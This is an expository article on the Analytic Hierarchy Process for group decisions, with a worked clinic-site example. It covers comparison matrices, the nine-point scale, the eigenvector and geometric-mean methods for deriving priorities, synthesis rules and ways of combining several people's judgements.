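# The Analytic Hierarchy Process for group decisions: pairwise comparison and the reliability of the judgements

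## What is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, and what problem was it built to solve?

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) is a method for choosing among several options when more than one consideration matters. Its users arrange the decision in levels, compare the items on each level two at a time, and use the answers to compute a weight for every item and a score for every option. The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed it in the 1970s, and governments and companies now use it, often in groups, to choose sites, rank projects and divide budgets. According to Cooper's *The Magic of the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP)* (2017), Wallenius and colleagues showed in 2008 that AHP and its later extension to networks were the most widely published methods for decisions with several criteria.

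### A choice between two clinic sites

Suppose a health authority wants to open a clinic and has found two possible sites, X and Y. A committee made up of a finance officer, a doctor and a planner has to choose between them. They agree that cost, access for patients and room to expand all matter. Site X is in the town centre on several bus routes, but the land is expensive and surrounded by other buildings. Site Y, on the edge of town, is cheaper and has an empty field beside it, but patients without a car would struggle to get there. The finance officer cares most about cost, the doctor about access and the planner about room to expand. In AHP, the two sites are called the alternatives, and cost, access and room to expand are called the criteria.

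The criteria have no common unit. Cost is measured in dollars, access perhaps in minutes of travel, and room to expand in square metres. Even when a criterion has a unit, the unit does not determine how much a given amount is worth to the people deciding. Saaty (1990) observes in *How to make a decision* that ten dollars and a hundred dollars are almost equally useless as a down payment on a new Mercedes, while at the grocer's a hundred is worth practically ten times as much as ten.

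A committee could give each site marks under each criterion and add them up. Y is better on cost and room, and X is better on access, so if the better site gets 2 marks under each criterion and the worse one gets 1, Y wins by 5 to 4. But if the doctor, who feels strongly about buses, gives X 9 marks for access instead of 2, X wins by 11 to 5, even though the order of the sites under each criterion has not changed. If the committee then divides the marks under each criterion by their sum, X still wins, by 1.57 to 1.43. Saaty calls this the most objectionable kind of number crunching, because when marks express only an order, a clever choice of marks can put almost any alternative on top.

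The committee needs numbers that express how much better one site is than another and that mean the same thing whoever writes them down. Saaty suggests a ratio scale, a set of positive numbers in which only the ratios carry meaning, so multiplying them all by the same positive number changes nothing. Weight is a familiar example, since a sack twice as heavy as another in kilograms is also twice as heavy in pounds. Access and political clout have no standard unit of measurement, so Saaty proposes building a new scale for each set of items from comparisons among those items alone.

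The members' disagreement is a separate problem. If they compare X and Y only as wholes, they learn little about why the doctor prefers X and the planner prefers Y. The two may see both sites the same way and differ only over how much access matters. Or they may differ over how bad the buses to Y are, which somebody could check.

### Decompose, compare, combine

Saaty (1980), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, rejects the old adage that one cannot compare apples and oranges. Both fruits have size, taste, aroma and juiciness; a person may prefer the apple in some of these respects and the orange in others, and may care more about taste than about size. The method follows this line of thought. It begins by splitting the decision into levels, which together form a hierarchy. The clinic needs only a small one:

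| Level | Items |
|---|---|
| Goal | The best site for the clinic |
| Criteria | Cost; access; room to expand |
| Alternatives | Site X; site Y |

Larger problems need more levels. Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, sketches a hierarchy for national transport planning with the welfare of the nation at the top, then possible futures for the country, then its provinces, and at the bottom the transport projects competing for funding. There is no fixed procedure for drawing up a hierarchy. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* recommends reading widely about the problem, listing every relevant concept in a free discussion, and then sorting the list into levels. It also recommends writing down what each item means before anyone starts comparing, to prevent arguments later.

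The sorting matters because a consideration left out of the hierarchy cannot affect the scores. For example, Saaty's wife and teenage son compared three high schools on six criteria, from learning to music classes, and debated the judgements at length. School B scored 0.38, school A 0.37 and school C 0.25, but the son went to A. School A was free and B charged close to $1,600 a year, but cost was not one of the six criteria.

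With the hierarchy in place, each committee member compares the items on each level in pairs. A judgement is the member's answer to which of two items has more of the property in question, and how many times more. Wedley (2017), in *Saaty 1977*, singles out the "how many times" as the step that set Saaty's procedure apart from older methods of paired comparison, which established only which item came first. In the clinic case, a member makes three judgements about the criteria (cost against access, cost against room, access against room) and then one about the two sites under each criterion, for a total of six per member and eighteen for the committee. Under cost, the member should say which site saves more, because asking "which site costs more?" would give the expensive site the high number.

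The judgements about one set of items go into a table, the comparison matrix. Suppose the finance officer judges cost to be 2 times as important as access, access 3 times as important as room to expand, and cost 6 times as important as room to expand:

| | Cost | Access | Room to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| **Access** | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Room to expand** | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

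Each row compares the criterion on the left with the criteria along the top. The finance officer supplied only the three numbers above the diagonal. The diagonal contains 1s because it compares each criterion with itself. The fractions below it are the reciprocals of the finance officer's numbers, so if cost is twice as important as access, access is half as important as cost.

One computes a priority for each item from such a matrix. A priority is a weight that shows the item's share of the whole, so the priorities in a set add up to 1. Here they are 0.6 for cost, 0.3 for access and 0.1 for room to expand, the only three numbers that sum to 1 and match the finance officer's ratios exactly. The sites get priorities under each criterion in the same way. The last step combines the levels, usually by multiplying each site's priority under a criterion by that criterion's priority and adding up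 the results for each site.

The finance officer's matrix is consistent, meaning that each judgement equals the one implied by the others (2 × 3 = 6). If the officer had said 4 instead of 6, the criteria would have kept the same order, but the ratios would have been inconsistent. Two judgements are enough to fix the weights of three criteria, but Saaty wants all three judgements because people can seldom pick out a minimum set they are certain of, and the extra judgements reveal errors. He expects some inconsistency in any real matrix and sets a limit on how much to tolerate. He also warns that a person can be highly consistent and know nothing about the actual situation.

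The process helps the committee by breaking one large disagreement into smaller ones. The doctor and the planner may find that they give nearly the same answers about the sites and disagree only about how much access matters relative to room to expand, and they can then argue about that.

### The nine-point scale

People do not naturally say that access is 4.3 times as important as cost. Saaty therefore tied a short list of verbal labels to the whole numbers from 1 to 9. He changed some of the labels between the 1977 paper and the 1990 one but kept the numbers:

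| Number | Label in 1977 | Label in 1990 | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal | Equal | The two items contribute equally |
| 3 | Weak | Moderate | Experience and judgement slightly favour one item |
| 5 | Essential or strong | Essential or strong | Experience and judgement strongly favour one item |
| 7 | Demonstrated | Very strong | Practice has shown one item's dominance |
| 9 | Absolute | Extreme | The evidence for one item is as strong as evidence can be |
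| 2, 4, 6, 8 | Intermediate | Intermediate | The judge wants a compromise between two neighbours |

A doctor who finds access strongly more important than cost enters a 5, and the reverse comparison becomes 1/5. For items very close together, Saaty allows finer steps from 1.1 to 1.9. The numbers are meant as real multiples, so a 6 stands for twice the ratio of a 3. It is unclear whether people who choose the word "moderate" have a ratio of 3 in mind, particularly as the word for 3 was changed from "weak" to "moderate" while the number stayed the same.

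Saaty stopped the scale at 9 because he wanted it to register every distinct shade of feeling, in steps of one unit, while letting a person keep all the steps in view at once. He drew on the psychologist George Miller, who had argued in 1956 that people can handle only about seven items at once, plus or minus two. Seven plus two gives nine, and 1 has to stand for equality, so the scale runs from 1 to 9. This is closer to an analogy than a derivation, because a limit on how many objects people can compare does not determine how large a ratio they can judge. Saaty also tried 25 other scales on five applications, including estimating distances, brightness and national wealth, and on the whole got the best results with 1 to 9.

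### Why pairs, and why levels

Saaty's argument for comparing pairs is easiest to see with physical objects. Suppose someone wants the relative weights of five parcels and has no scales. They could lift each parcel and guess its weight in pounds, or they could lift two parcels alternately until it is clear how many times heavier one is than the other, and repeat this for every pair. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* concedes that comparing pairs takes more steps but argues that each step is simpler, since the judge attends to only two objects and how they relate. Saaty explains in an interview, Ferretti and Saaty (2014), *Questions and Answers*, that the judge uses the smaller object as the unit and estimates the larger as a multiple of it. The judge therefore doesn't need to think in pounds. The levels of the hierarchy narrow the task further by letting the judge compare a pair on a single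 property. For example, a committee member who compares X and Y on access can ignore the price of land.

The number of pairs grows fast. A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 criteria need 3 judgements, 7 need 21, and 98 items would need 4,753. Saaty again drew on Miller's limit and took seven as a practical ceiling for one set, since he expected judgements on more items to become inconsistent. He split larger sets into clusters. In his example, he divides 98 items into seven clusters of fourteen and compares the clusters, which takes 21 judgements. He then splits each cluster into two halves of seven and compares the halves, which takes 7 more. Comparing the items within the fourteen halves takes 14 times 21, or 294, which brings the total to 322.

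Saaty decided against clusters of two, although they would need even fewer comparisons, because small sets contain few surplus judgements and he relied on the surplus to average out mistakes. He describes a trade-off in which smaller sets give better consistency and larger ones match reality better.

Clusters also help when items are too far apart to compare on a scale that ends at 9. No one can usefully say how many times larger a watermelon is than a cherry tomato. Cooper describes a classroom exercise in which students compare the tomato with a plum and other fruit, then the plum with a grapefruit, and so on up to a group that includes the watermelon. Each group shares an item with the next, and that item links their measurements. The clinic committee will not need this unless one of its sites is much worse than the other on some criterion, but a government ranking hundreds of projects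 might.

### Where the method came from

Saaty encountered the problem that AHP was built to solve in the 1960s, when he worked for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the part of the US State Department that negotiated with the Soviet Union. INFORMS (2017), the professional society for operations research, traces AHP to that work. In *A Personal View of the Development of the AHP*, his widow, Rozann Saaty (2017), recalls his conclusion that most decisions there came down to intangibles and emotions that no one could quantify. The negotiators had to judge, for example, how many Soviet weapons equalled how many American ones. Saaty headed a research team that included three Nobel Prize winners, but by the time the team had modelled a situation, the negotiators had moved on.

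The method dates from the autumn of 1971, when Saaty was working on contingency planning for the Department of Defense. Rozann Saaty calls a typewritten report from the same period its birth document. The report dealt with war reserve stock and was written for the Logistics Management Institute, a Navy think tank. The job was to rank all the Navy's war materiel by priority, from toilet seats to tanks, and an appendix already contains the comparison matrix and the weighted sum. A study of how to ration electricity among industries followed in 1972. Saaty dates the origins of the scale to June and July of that year, when he was in Cairo analysing Egypt's economic, political and military position. In 1973 he directed a transport study for Sudan, which produced priorities and an investment plan for projects in the late 1980s. He regarded this study as the point where the method matured.

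The theory first appeared in print in 1977, in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*, but it got its name a few years later. Wedley points out that ratio measurement, matrices of paired comparisons, hierarchies and the matrix algebra behind the priorities were already well established, and that Saaty used and combined them in a new way. The book *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* followed in 1980. Users still needed a computer, and access to one was difficult. When Wedley tried out a related procedure on volunteers in Melbourne in 1981, he had to connect them to a university mainframe by telephone. The program *Expert Choice* came out in 1983. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process—An Exposition* (Forman and Gass, 2001) lists it under the names of Ernest Forman, Saaty and two colleagues. Wedley considers such early programs, along with cheap microcomputers, essential to the spread of AHP.

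AHP rests on the claim that ordinary people can supply usable ratio judgements at every level of a hierarchy. The clinic committee can rely on its scores only if the doctor can say roughly how many times more access matters than cost, and the planner can compare X and Y on room to expand in the same way. Saaty, as quoted by Cooper, started from how "ordinary people process information" and how they express the strength of their judgements. Rozann Saaty calls the invention of a scale that joined words to absolute numbers "a major leap into the unknown". *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* reports that lawyers, engineers, scientists "and even children" had all found the comparisons easy and natural, and Wedley's volunteers seemed to agree that the resulting priorities represented their values. This evidence is encouraging but not very strong, because it comes from the inventor and an early enthusiast,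 and people can feel comfortable with a question and still answer it badly.

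## How do pairwise comparisons become a ranking?

The finance officer's judgements about the clinic were perfectly consistent, so only one set of priorities could match them. Real judgements are seldom this consistent. Suppose the officer now judges cost to be 3 times as important as access, cost 5 times as important as room to expand, and access 2 times as important as room to expand. The first and last judgements imply that cost is 6 times as important as room to expand, but the officer said 5. No set of priorities can match all three judgements, so the calculated priorities have to be a compromise.

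The committee has also learned that the field beside Y floods and nobody may build on it, while the owner of the building next to X wants to sell, so X now has the better prospects for expansion. The officer judges X to be half as good as Y on cost, 4 times as good on access and 3 times as good on room to expand.

### The clinic calculation

The simplest way to get priorities from an inconsistent matrix is the row geometric mean method. One multiplies the numbers in each row, takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of items, and divides each root by the sum of the roots. With three criteria the root is a cube root:

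| | Cost | Access | Room to expand | Product | Cube root | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 2.466 | 0.648 |
| **Access** | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.874 | 0.230 |
| **Room to expand** | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/10 | 0.464 | 0.122 |

The cube roots add up to 3.804, and 2.466 divided by 3.804 is 0.648. The geometric mean suits ratios because opposite judgements cancel out. The geometric mean of 2 and 1/2 is 1, whereas their ordinary average is 1.25.

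These priorities imply that cost is 2.82 times as important as access, where the officer said 3, and 5.31 times as important as room, where the officer said 5. They also imply that access is 1.88 times as important as room, where the officer said 2. Each ratio differs from the officer's judgement by the same factor, about 6 per cent, so the method has spread the inconsistency evenly.

The sites need less work, since there are only two of them. If X is half as good as Y on cost, their shares are 1/3 and 2/3. A judgement of 4 on access gives 0.8 and 0.2, and a judgement of 3 on room gives 0.75 and 0.25. The last step is the usual weighted sum, known as additive synthesis:

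| Criterion | Priority | Share of X | Share of Y | Weighted, X | Weighted, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.648 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
| Access | 0.230 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.184 | 0.046 |
| Room to expand | 0.122 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| **Score** | | | | **0.491** | **0.509** |

The scores come from unrounded figures. Y ranks first, although X is better on two of the three criteria, because the officer gives cost almost two thirds of the weight. The margin is less than 0.02, so a slight change in one judgement could reverse the result.

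### The eigenvector method

Saaty derived priorities differently, starting from the ideal case of a consistent matrix. In the officer's earlier matrix, which was consistent, the priorities were 0.6 for cost, 0.3 for access and 0.1 for room, and the cost row was 1, 2, 6. Multiplying each entry in that row by the priority of its column's criterion and adding the results gives 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.8, which is 3 times the priority of cost. The access and room rows give 0.9 and 0.3, which are also 3 times their priorities.

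In a consistent matrix comparing n items, the entry for item i against item j is wᵢ/wⱼ, the ratio of their true weights. Multiplying each entry in row i by the corresponding wⱼ gives wᵢ, so the n products in the row add up to nwᵢ. If A is the matrix and w is the list of weights, then Aw = nw. Multiplying w by A scales the weights without changing their proportions, so w is called an eigenvector of A, and the scaling factor n is its eigenvalue.

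When the judgements are inconsistent, no weights satisfy Aw = nw. Saaty therefore replaces n with λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. He solves Aw = λmax·w and uses w as the priorities. For the officer's new matrix, λmax is 3.004.

Saaty showed that λmax can never be smaller than n. Dividing each row's equation by wᵢ makes every row add up to λmax, so the n rows together add up to nλmax. The diagonal contributes n to this total, and each pair of items contributes y + 1/y, where y is the judgement divided by the ratio of the two weights. A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and equals 2 only when the number is 1. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so nλmax is at least n + n(n − 1) = n². Therefore λmax is at least n, and it equals n only if every judgement equals the ratio of the two weights. Saaty bases his measure of inconsistency, the consistency ratio, on the gap between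 λmax and n.

A matrix can have several eigenvectors, and those with negative or complex entries are useless as weights. *On the Measurement of Intangibles* (Saaty, 2013) explains that, by the Perron-Frobenius theorem, any square matrix of positive numbers has a positive eigenvalue larger in absolute value than all the others, and that this eigenvalue has exactly one positive eigenvector whose entries sum to 1. Every comparison matrix therefore yields one set of positive priorities, however inconsistent its judgements are. The theorem does not show that these priorities are the best summary of the judgements.

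To compute the eigenvector, Saaty (1991), in *Some Mathematical Concepts of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, raises the matrix to higher and higher powers, adds up the rows and divides by the total, stopping when the priorities barely change from one power to the next. One can get the same result by starting with equal weights, multiplying them by the matrix, rescaling them to sum to 1, and repeating. For the officer's matrix this takes three rounds:

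| Round | Cost | Access | Room to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.641 | 0.238 | 0.121 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.230 | 0.122 |

The process converges because λmax is larger than the other eigenvalues, so each multiplication shrinks the influence of the other eigenvectors relative to the principal one.

### Saaty's case for the eigenvector

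The two methods give the officer the same priorities. They agree for every consistent matrix and, as Williams and Crawford (1980) proved in *Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, for every matrix of three items. Three items form a single loop of comparisons. The officer's loop, from cost to access to room, has one discrepancy, 6 against 5, and both methods divide it equally among the three judgements. Four or more items form several loops, whose discrepancies can conflict, and then the methods may disagree.

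Saaty argued early on that the eigenvector should stay close to the right weights if the judgements are nearly consistent, because it gives the right weights for a consistent matrix and changes only slightly when the entries change slightly. But many other rules have the same two properties. Crawford and Williams (1985), in *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, list the row sums and any single column of the matrix among them.

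Saaty (2001), in his later *Decision-Making with the AHP*, argues that one item can dominate another directly or through a third. The officer directly rates cost as 5 times as important as room, but the comparisons through access give 3 × 2 = 6. Squaring the matrix adds up all the two-step estimates, and cubing it adds up the three-step estimates. Saaty turns the row sums of each power into shares and averages them over longer and longer paths. The average converges on the principal eigenvector, which he calls "the only possible candidate" for deriving priorities.

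He contrasts this with methods that look for the weights closest to the judgements, since there are infinitely many ways to define "closest" and they can contradict each other. For one matrix of three items, he shows that least squares on the raw numbers ranks the second item highest, while least squares on their logarithms ranks the first item highest. However, least squares on the logarithms is the row geometric mean method, and with three items it gives the same weights as the eigenvector method. The example therefore counts against least squares on the raw numbers, but not against the row geometric mean, which is the eigenvector method's main rival.

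The argument from paths also depends on a choice. Dijkstra (2011), in *On the extraction of weights from pairwise comparison matrices*, points out that Saaty adds the path estimates, although each is a product of ratios. Taking their geometric mean instead gives exactly the row geometric mean, for paths of any length and without going to a limit. Barzilai (1996), in *On the Derivation of AHP Priorities*, calls Saaty's reasoning circular because measuring dominance this way already amounts to using the eigenvector. I think that is basically right, because someone who does not already prefer adding the path estimates has no reason to accept the conclusion.

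### The case for the geometric mean

According to Csató (2017), in *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom*, the method goes back to Rabinowitz in 1976 and to De Graan and to Crawford and Williams in 1980. Williams and Crawford worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that was advising the US Air Force, and they treated the problem as one of statistical estimation. They assume that true weights exist and that each judgement is the true ratio multiplied by a random error. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

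log aᵢⱼ = log wᵢ − log wⱼ + error

One can then choose the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors, as in ordinary regression. The solution for log wᵢ is the average of the logarithms in row i, so wᵢ is the geometric mean of the row. If the errors are independent, equally variable and normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, these weights are also the maximum likelihood estimates, the ones that make the observed judgements most probable. The same approach can handle missing comparisons or several judges, but the simple formula no longer applies.

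Williams and Crawford also compared the methods by simulation. They started from known weights for 5, 7 or 10 items, disturbed the ratios at random, and checked which method came closer to the known weights. They ran 1,000 trials for each setting. The two methods were nearly equal when the errors were small, but the geometric mean was closer when they were large. This held when the logarithms of the errors were normally distributed, where theory favours the geometric mean, and also under a quite different error distribution. It is still unclear how well either distribution describes human mistakes. Three decades later, Dijkstra knew of no study that had reported and analysed the errors in real comparison matrices.

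Barzilai tries to settle the matter without assuming anything about errors. He sets two requirements, or axioms:

1. The method must return the true weights when the matrix is consistent.
2. The weight of an item must not depend on comparisons among the other items.

He scales the weights so that their product is 1, and proves that only the row geometric mean then satisfies both axioms. In the officer's matrix, for example, the second axiom means that the weight of cost can depend only on the cost row, 1, 3, 5. A consistent matrix with this cost row has weights for cost, access and room in the ratio 1 : 1/3 : 1/5. The first axiom requires the method to recover that ratio, so if the product of the weights is 1, the weight of cost must be the cube root of 15. Cost must have the same weight in the officer's matrix, because the cost row is the same. The argument works for any row of any matrix.

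Dijkstra shares the conclusion but is rightly uneasy about the second axiom. If the weights must sum to 1, as they usually do in AHP, the weight of cost depends on how access compares with room, even under the geometric mean. The proof therefore relies heavily on setting the product of the weights to 1. Dijkstra finds no substantive argument for this choice, although he grants that it is sensible within a hierarchy.

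Barzilai's other complaint, which does not depend on the scaling, is that the wording of the question may change how the eigenvector method orders the items. Asking how many times less important cost is than access, rather than how many times more, yields the same information, so the priorities should simply turn into their reciprocals. The geometric mean meets this condition, but the eigenvector method can fail it when there are four or more items.

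Dijkstra examines a family of methods that minimise some reasonable measure of inconsistency and finds that all of them pass this test. Only the geometric mean also gives the same result whether one merges several matrices before or after deriving weights. He admits that both sides of the debate rely heavily on words like "natural" and "plausible", and recommends the geometric mean as a dependable method for general use.

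### Five failures of the eigenvector method

In *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, Bozóki and Csató (2026) bring together five desirable properties that the row geometric mean always has, and prove with at least one counterexample for each that the eigenvector method can lack them.

The eigenvector method can rank items differently depending on whether people are asked how much better or how much worse one item is than another. In one matrix of five items, with a consistency ratio of about 0.08 (below Saaty's usual limit of 0.1), the eigenvector gives the second item 0.390 and the first 0.366. When the question is reversed, the first item leads by 0.406 to 0.364. The row geometric mean also puts the first item ahead, by 0.387 to 0.373, so the two main methods can pick different winners from judgements that meet Saaty's limit. In a simulation with 18 million matrices, *Right-left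 asymmetry of the eigenvector method* (Csató, 2022) found that the geometric mean lies almost midway between the eigenvector results for the two wordings.

The eigenvector method can also fail for groups. It can rank the same item first for each of two people, yet rank a different item first when their matrices are merged.

The eigenvector method's ranking can also depend on which numbers are assigned to the verbal judgements. Suppose six chess players all play one another, and each win is entered as p and each loss as 1/p. In one tournament, the weakest player has won only once, against one of the two strongest. The eigenvector method ranks this player last if p is below roughly 3.5, but above three players with two wins each if p is larger. Under the geometric mean, the order is the same for every p above 1, because changing p raises all the entries to a power, which raises every row's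 mean to the same power. This matters for AHP because the choice of 3 for "moderate" and 5 for "strong" is partly a convention.

Changing a judgement in an item's favour can lower that item's rank. In an example with six items, raising one judgement for the first item from 0.3 to 0.5 drops it below the fifth. But this seems to be rare. Csató and Petróczy checked all of the roughly 24 million matrices of four items on the nine-point scale and found no case. In random matrices of five to nine items, they found no case when the consistency ratio was below 0.2, but it occurred in about 2 per cent of heavily inconsistent matrices.

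The fifth failure is inefficiency, meaning that other weights fit at least one judgement better and none worse. In an example with four items, the judgements of the first item against the others are 2, 4 and 7, while the eigenvector gives ratios of 1.96, 3.63 and 6.52. Raising the first item's weight by about 2 per cent changes these to 2, 3.71 and 6.66, which brings all three closer to the judgements without changing the other ratios. Furtado and Johnson found inefficient eigenvectors in around 10 per cent of random matrices with four to six items, and in under 1 per cent of those with 17 or more.

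The geometric mean always gives efficient weights, but efficiency is an easy condition to meet. Furtado and Johnson (2026) note in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons* that every inconsistent matrix has infinitely many efficient sets of weights, and that even a single column of the matrix is one of them.

How much this matters in practice is less certain. When Williams and Crawford applied both methods to one buyer's judgements about five cars, the final scores differed by at most 0.003 and the ranking was the same. *Some Notes on the Similarity of Priority Vectors* (Mazurek, Kułakowski and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study that found the differences "small beyond human perception" for matrices that are not too inconsistent. It also derives a condition that guarantees identical rankings, but the condition is too strict to be much help. The two methods always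 agree for three items, yet only 4 per cent of the simulated three-item matrices met it. Bozóki and Csató say it remains largely unknown whether the failures are common outside badly inconsistent matrices.

*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) reports no universal agreement on the best method, though many studies favour the geometric mean. The arguments for it seem stronger to me, and it is easier to compute. Saaty treated it as an approximation and warned against using it for important decisions because it might change the ranking. That warning assumes that the eigenvector's ranking is correct. The eigenvector method remains more popular.

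### Adding or multiplying

For the clinic, all this makes no difference, because there are only three criteria and two sites. The rule for combining the levels makes more of a difference. In multiplicative synthesis, one raises each site's priority under a criterion to the power of that criterion's weight and multiplies the results. Only the ratio between the sites matters, so the calculation is short:

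X/Y = (1/2)^0.648 × 4^0.230 × 3^0.122 = 0.638 × 1.375 × 1.143 = 1.003

The scores, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.501 for X and 0.499 for Y. X now wins, even though the finance officer's judgements have not changed.

The two rules treat large ratios differently. Additive synthesis uses shares, which cannot exceed 1. If the officer judged X to be 8 times as good on access instead of 4, X's share would rise only from 0.80 to 0.89. In multiplicative synthesis, every doubling of the ratio has the same effect. X's big advantage on access therefore counts for slightly more, which is enough to put X ahead when the scores are this close.

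Barzilai argues for multiplicative synthesis. Combined with the geometric mean, it gives the same answer regardless of the order of operations, and it prevents one well-known type of rank reversal, in which adding or removing an alternative changes the order of the others. Saaty replies with an example in which three alternatives earn 200, 300 and 500 dollars under one criterion and 150, 50 and 100 under another. The first two each earn 350 dollars in total, so they should tie. The criteria account for 1,000 and 300 of the 1,300 dollars, so he gives them weights of 10/13 and 3/13. Additive synthesis yields 0.269, 0.269 and 0.462, which are the correct shares of the money. Multiplicative synthesis yields 0.256, 0.272 and 0.472, which wrongly ranks the second alternative above the first.

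This is a good argument for adding when the criteria share a unit and the weights reflect how much of that unit each criterion contributes. But the clinic's criteria have no common unit, and there is no true total to recover. The scores of 0.491 against 0.509, and of 0.501 against 0.499, suggest that the officer's judgements barely separate the two sites.

### More levels and more judgements

A larger hierarchy repeats the same steps. Suppose the committee splits cost into the price of the land and running costs, and the officer judges the land price to be 3 times as important as running costs. Their priorities within cost are then 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying these by the weight of cost gives 0.75 × 0.648 = 0.486 for the land price and 0.25 × 0.648 = 0.162 for running costs. The sites must then be compared under each of these instead of under cost as a whole. With further levels, one multiplies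 all the priorities on the path from the goal down to an item. An item under several criteria has several paths, and additive synthesis sums their products. Saaty writes this as a chain of matrix products, with one matrix for each level.

Nobody has to compare running costs with access directly, because their weights, 0.162 and 0.230, already imply a ratio of about 0.7. Dijkstra shows that if one combines the original and implied comparisons in one large matrix, the geometric means of its rows reproduce the original weights. The eigenvector method does so only in special cases, such as when the original matrices are consistent.

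The price of the method is the number of judgements. With n criteria and m alternatives on two levels, each person has to make

n(n − 1)/2 + n × m(m − 1)/2

judgements, first on the criteria and then on the alternatives under every criterion. In an example from Saaty's 2013 article, a family chooses among three houses on eight criteria, which takes 28 + 24 = 52 judgements.

With six criteria and six alternatives, each person makes 105 judgements, 15 to compare the criteria and 15 to compare the alternatives under each of the six criteria. At half a minute per judgement, that takes more than 50 minutes, and a committee of ten would have to supply 1,050 judgements. A seventh criterion would add 21 judgements per person, and a seventh alternative would add 36. If the judgements were sure to be consistent, 35 would be enough to fix all the weights. The other two thirds are redundant, which Saaty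 wanted as a protection against mistakes.

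## How are several people's judgements combined?

The finance officer's judgements put site Y ahead of site X by less than 0.02. A doctor and a planner on the clinic committee have now answered the same six questions, and they disagree with the officer about what matters most. The officer judges cost to be 3 times as important as access, while the doctor judges access to be 4 times as important as cost. The committee needs to reach one decision from the three sets of answers.

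### Four routes to a group result

The members can discuss each comparison until they agree on a number. They then fill in one matrix for each set of items, and the calculation is the same as for one person. Ramanathan (1996), in *Group Decision Making Using Multiplicative AHP*, considers unanimous agreement the best way to reach a group decision, but notes that members may lack the time for it or differ on basic aspects of the problem.

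If the committee members cannot agree, they have to combine their judgements by averaging. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, concentrate on two ways of doing this. In the aggregation of individual judgements (AIJ), the committee merges the three members' answers to each question and then computes a single set of priorities. In the aggregation of individual priorities (AIP), the committee does the whole calculation separately for each member and then averages the final scores.

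The fourth route makes the members a level of the hierarchy, between the goal and the criteria. Each member gets a weight and a separate branch of criteria and sites. Additive synthesis then multiplies each member's scores by that member's weight and adds the results, which is the same as AIP with a weighted arithmetic mean.

Suppose the committee's answers are as follows. The last column merges them with the geometric mean:

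| Judgement | Finance officer | Doctor | Planner | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost against access | 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Cost against room to expand | 5 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.494 |
| Access against room to expand | 2 | 8 | 1/3 | 1.747 |
| X against Y on cost | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.397 |
| X against Y on access | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.160 |
| X against Y on room to expand | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.884 |
| **Score of X** | **0.491** | **0.745** | **0.670** | **0.603** |

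Under AIJ, the merged judgements give weights of 0.360 for cost, 0.404 for access and 0.236 for room, and X scores 0.603. Under AIP, the arithmetic mean of the three members' scores for X is 0.635. Taking geometric means of the scores for X and Y instead, and rescaling them to sum to 1, gives X 0.641. X wins in all three calculations, and only the finance officer preferred Y.

The merged judgements can conceal disagreement. They make cost and access almost equally important, but only the planner thinks so. Ramanathan therefore measures how far each member's priorities lie from the group's. In an example with four members, two each account for about 31 per cent of the total deviation, and another for only 16 per cent. A committee can use such figures to decide whom to ask for an explanation.

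### Why AIJ uses the geometric mean

Suppose one member says that cost is 3 times as important as access, and another says that it is 1/3 as important. These views are exact opposites, so the merged judgement ought to be 1. Their arithmetic mean is 1.67, which makes cost more important. If the committee had asked how important access is compared with cost, the answers would have been 1/3 and 3, and the arithmetic mean, still 1.67, would have made access more important. The geometric mean is 1 whichever way the committee asks.

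The geometric mean is not just one rule among many that pass this test. The mathematician János Aczél and Saaty proved in 1983 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, states them for a function f that merges the judgements x₁, …, xₙ of n people:

1. **Separability.** Each judgement enters the result separately and in the same way, so f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(x₁) ∘ g(x₂) ∘ … ∘ g(xₙ). Here g is a function that takes an interval of positive numbers onto another interval, and ∘ is a continuous way of combining two numbers. It must be associative, so that the grouping makes no difference, and cancellative, so that a ∘ b = a ∘ c only if b = c.
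2. **Unanimity.** If everyone gives the judgement x, the merged judgement is x.
3. **Homogeneity.** If everyone's judgement becomes u times as large, so does the merged judgement.
4. **Reciprocity.** Merging the reciprocals 1/x₁, …, 1/xₙ gives the reciprocal of the merged judgement.

Only the geometric mean and the power means satisfy the first three conditions. A power mean is found by raising each judgement to some nonzero power γ, averaging the results, and taking the γth root. The arithmetic mean is the power mean with γ = 1. The fourth condition rules out all the power means, even if it is required to hold for only one set of judgements that are not all equal.

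The proof goes roughly like this. A continuous, associative and cancellative operation on an interval is ordinary addition in disguise: there is a continuous, strictly increasing or decreasing function h such that h(a ∘ b) = h(a) + h(b). Separability therefore gives

h(f) = h(g(x₁)) + … + h(g(xₙ)).

If everyone says x, unanimity makes the left side h(x), and the right side consists of n equal terms. Each term must be h(x)/n, so in general

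h(f) = [h(x₁) + … + h(xₙ)]/n.

The rule transforms the judgements, takes their ordinary average and applies the inverse transformation to the result. Homogeneity allows only two kinds of transformation, apart from constants that make no difference. The logarithm gives the geometric mean, and a power function gives a power mean.

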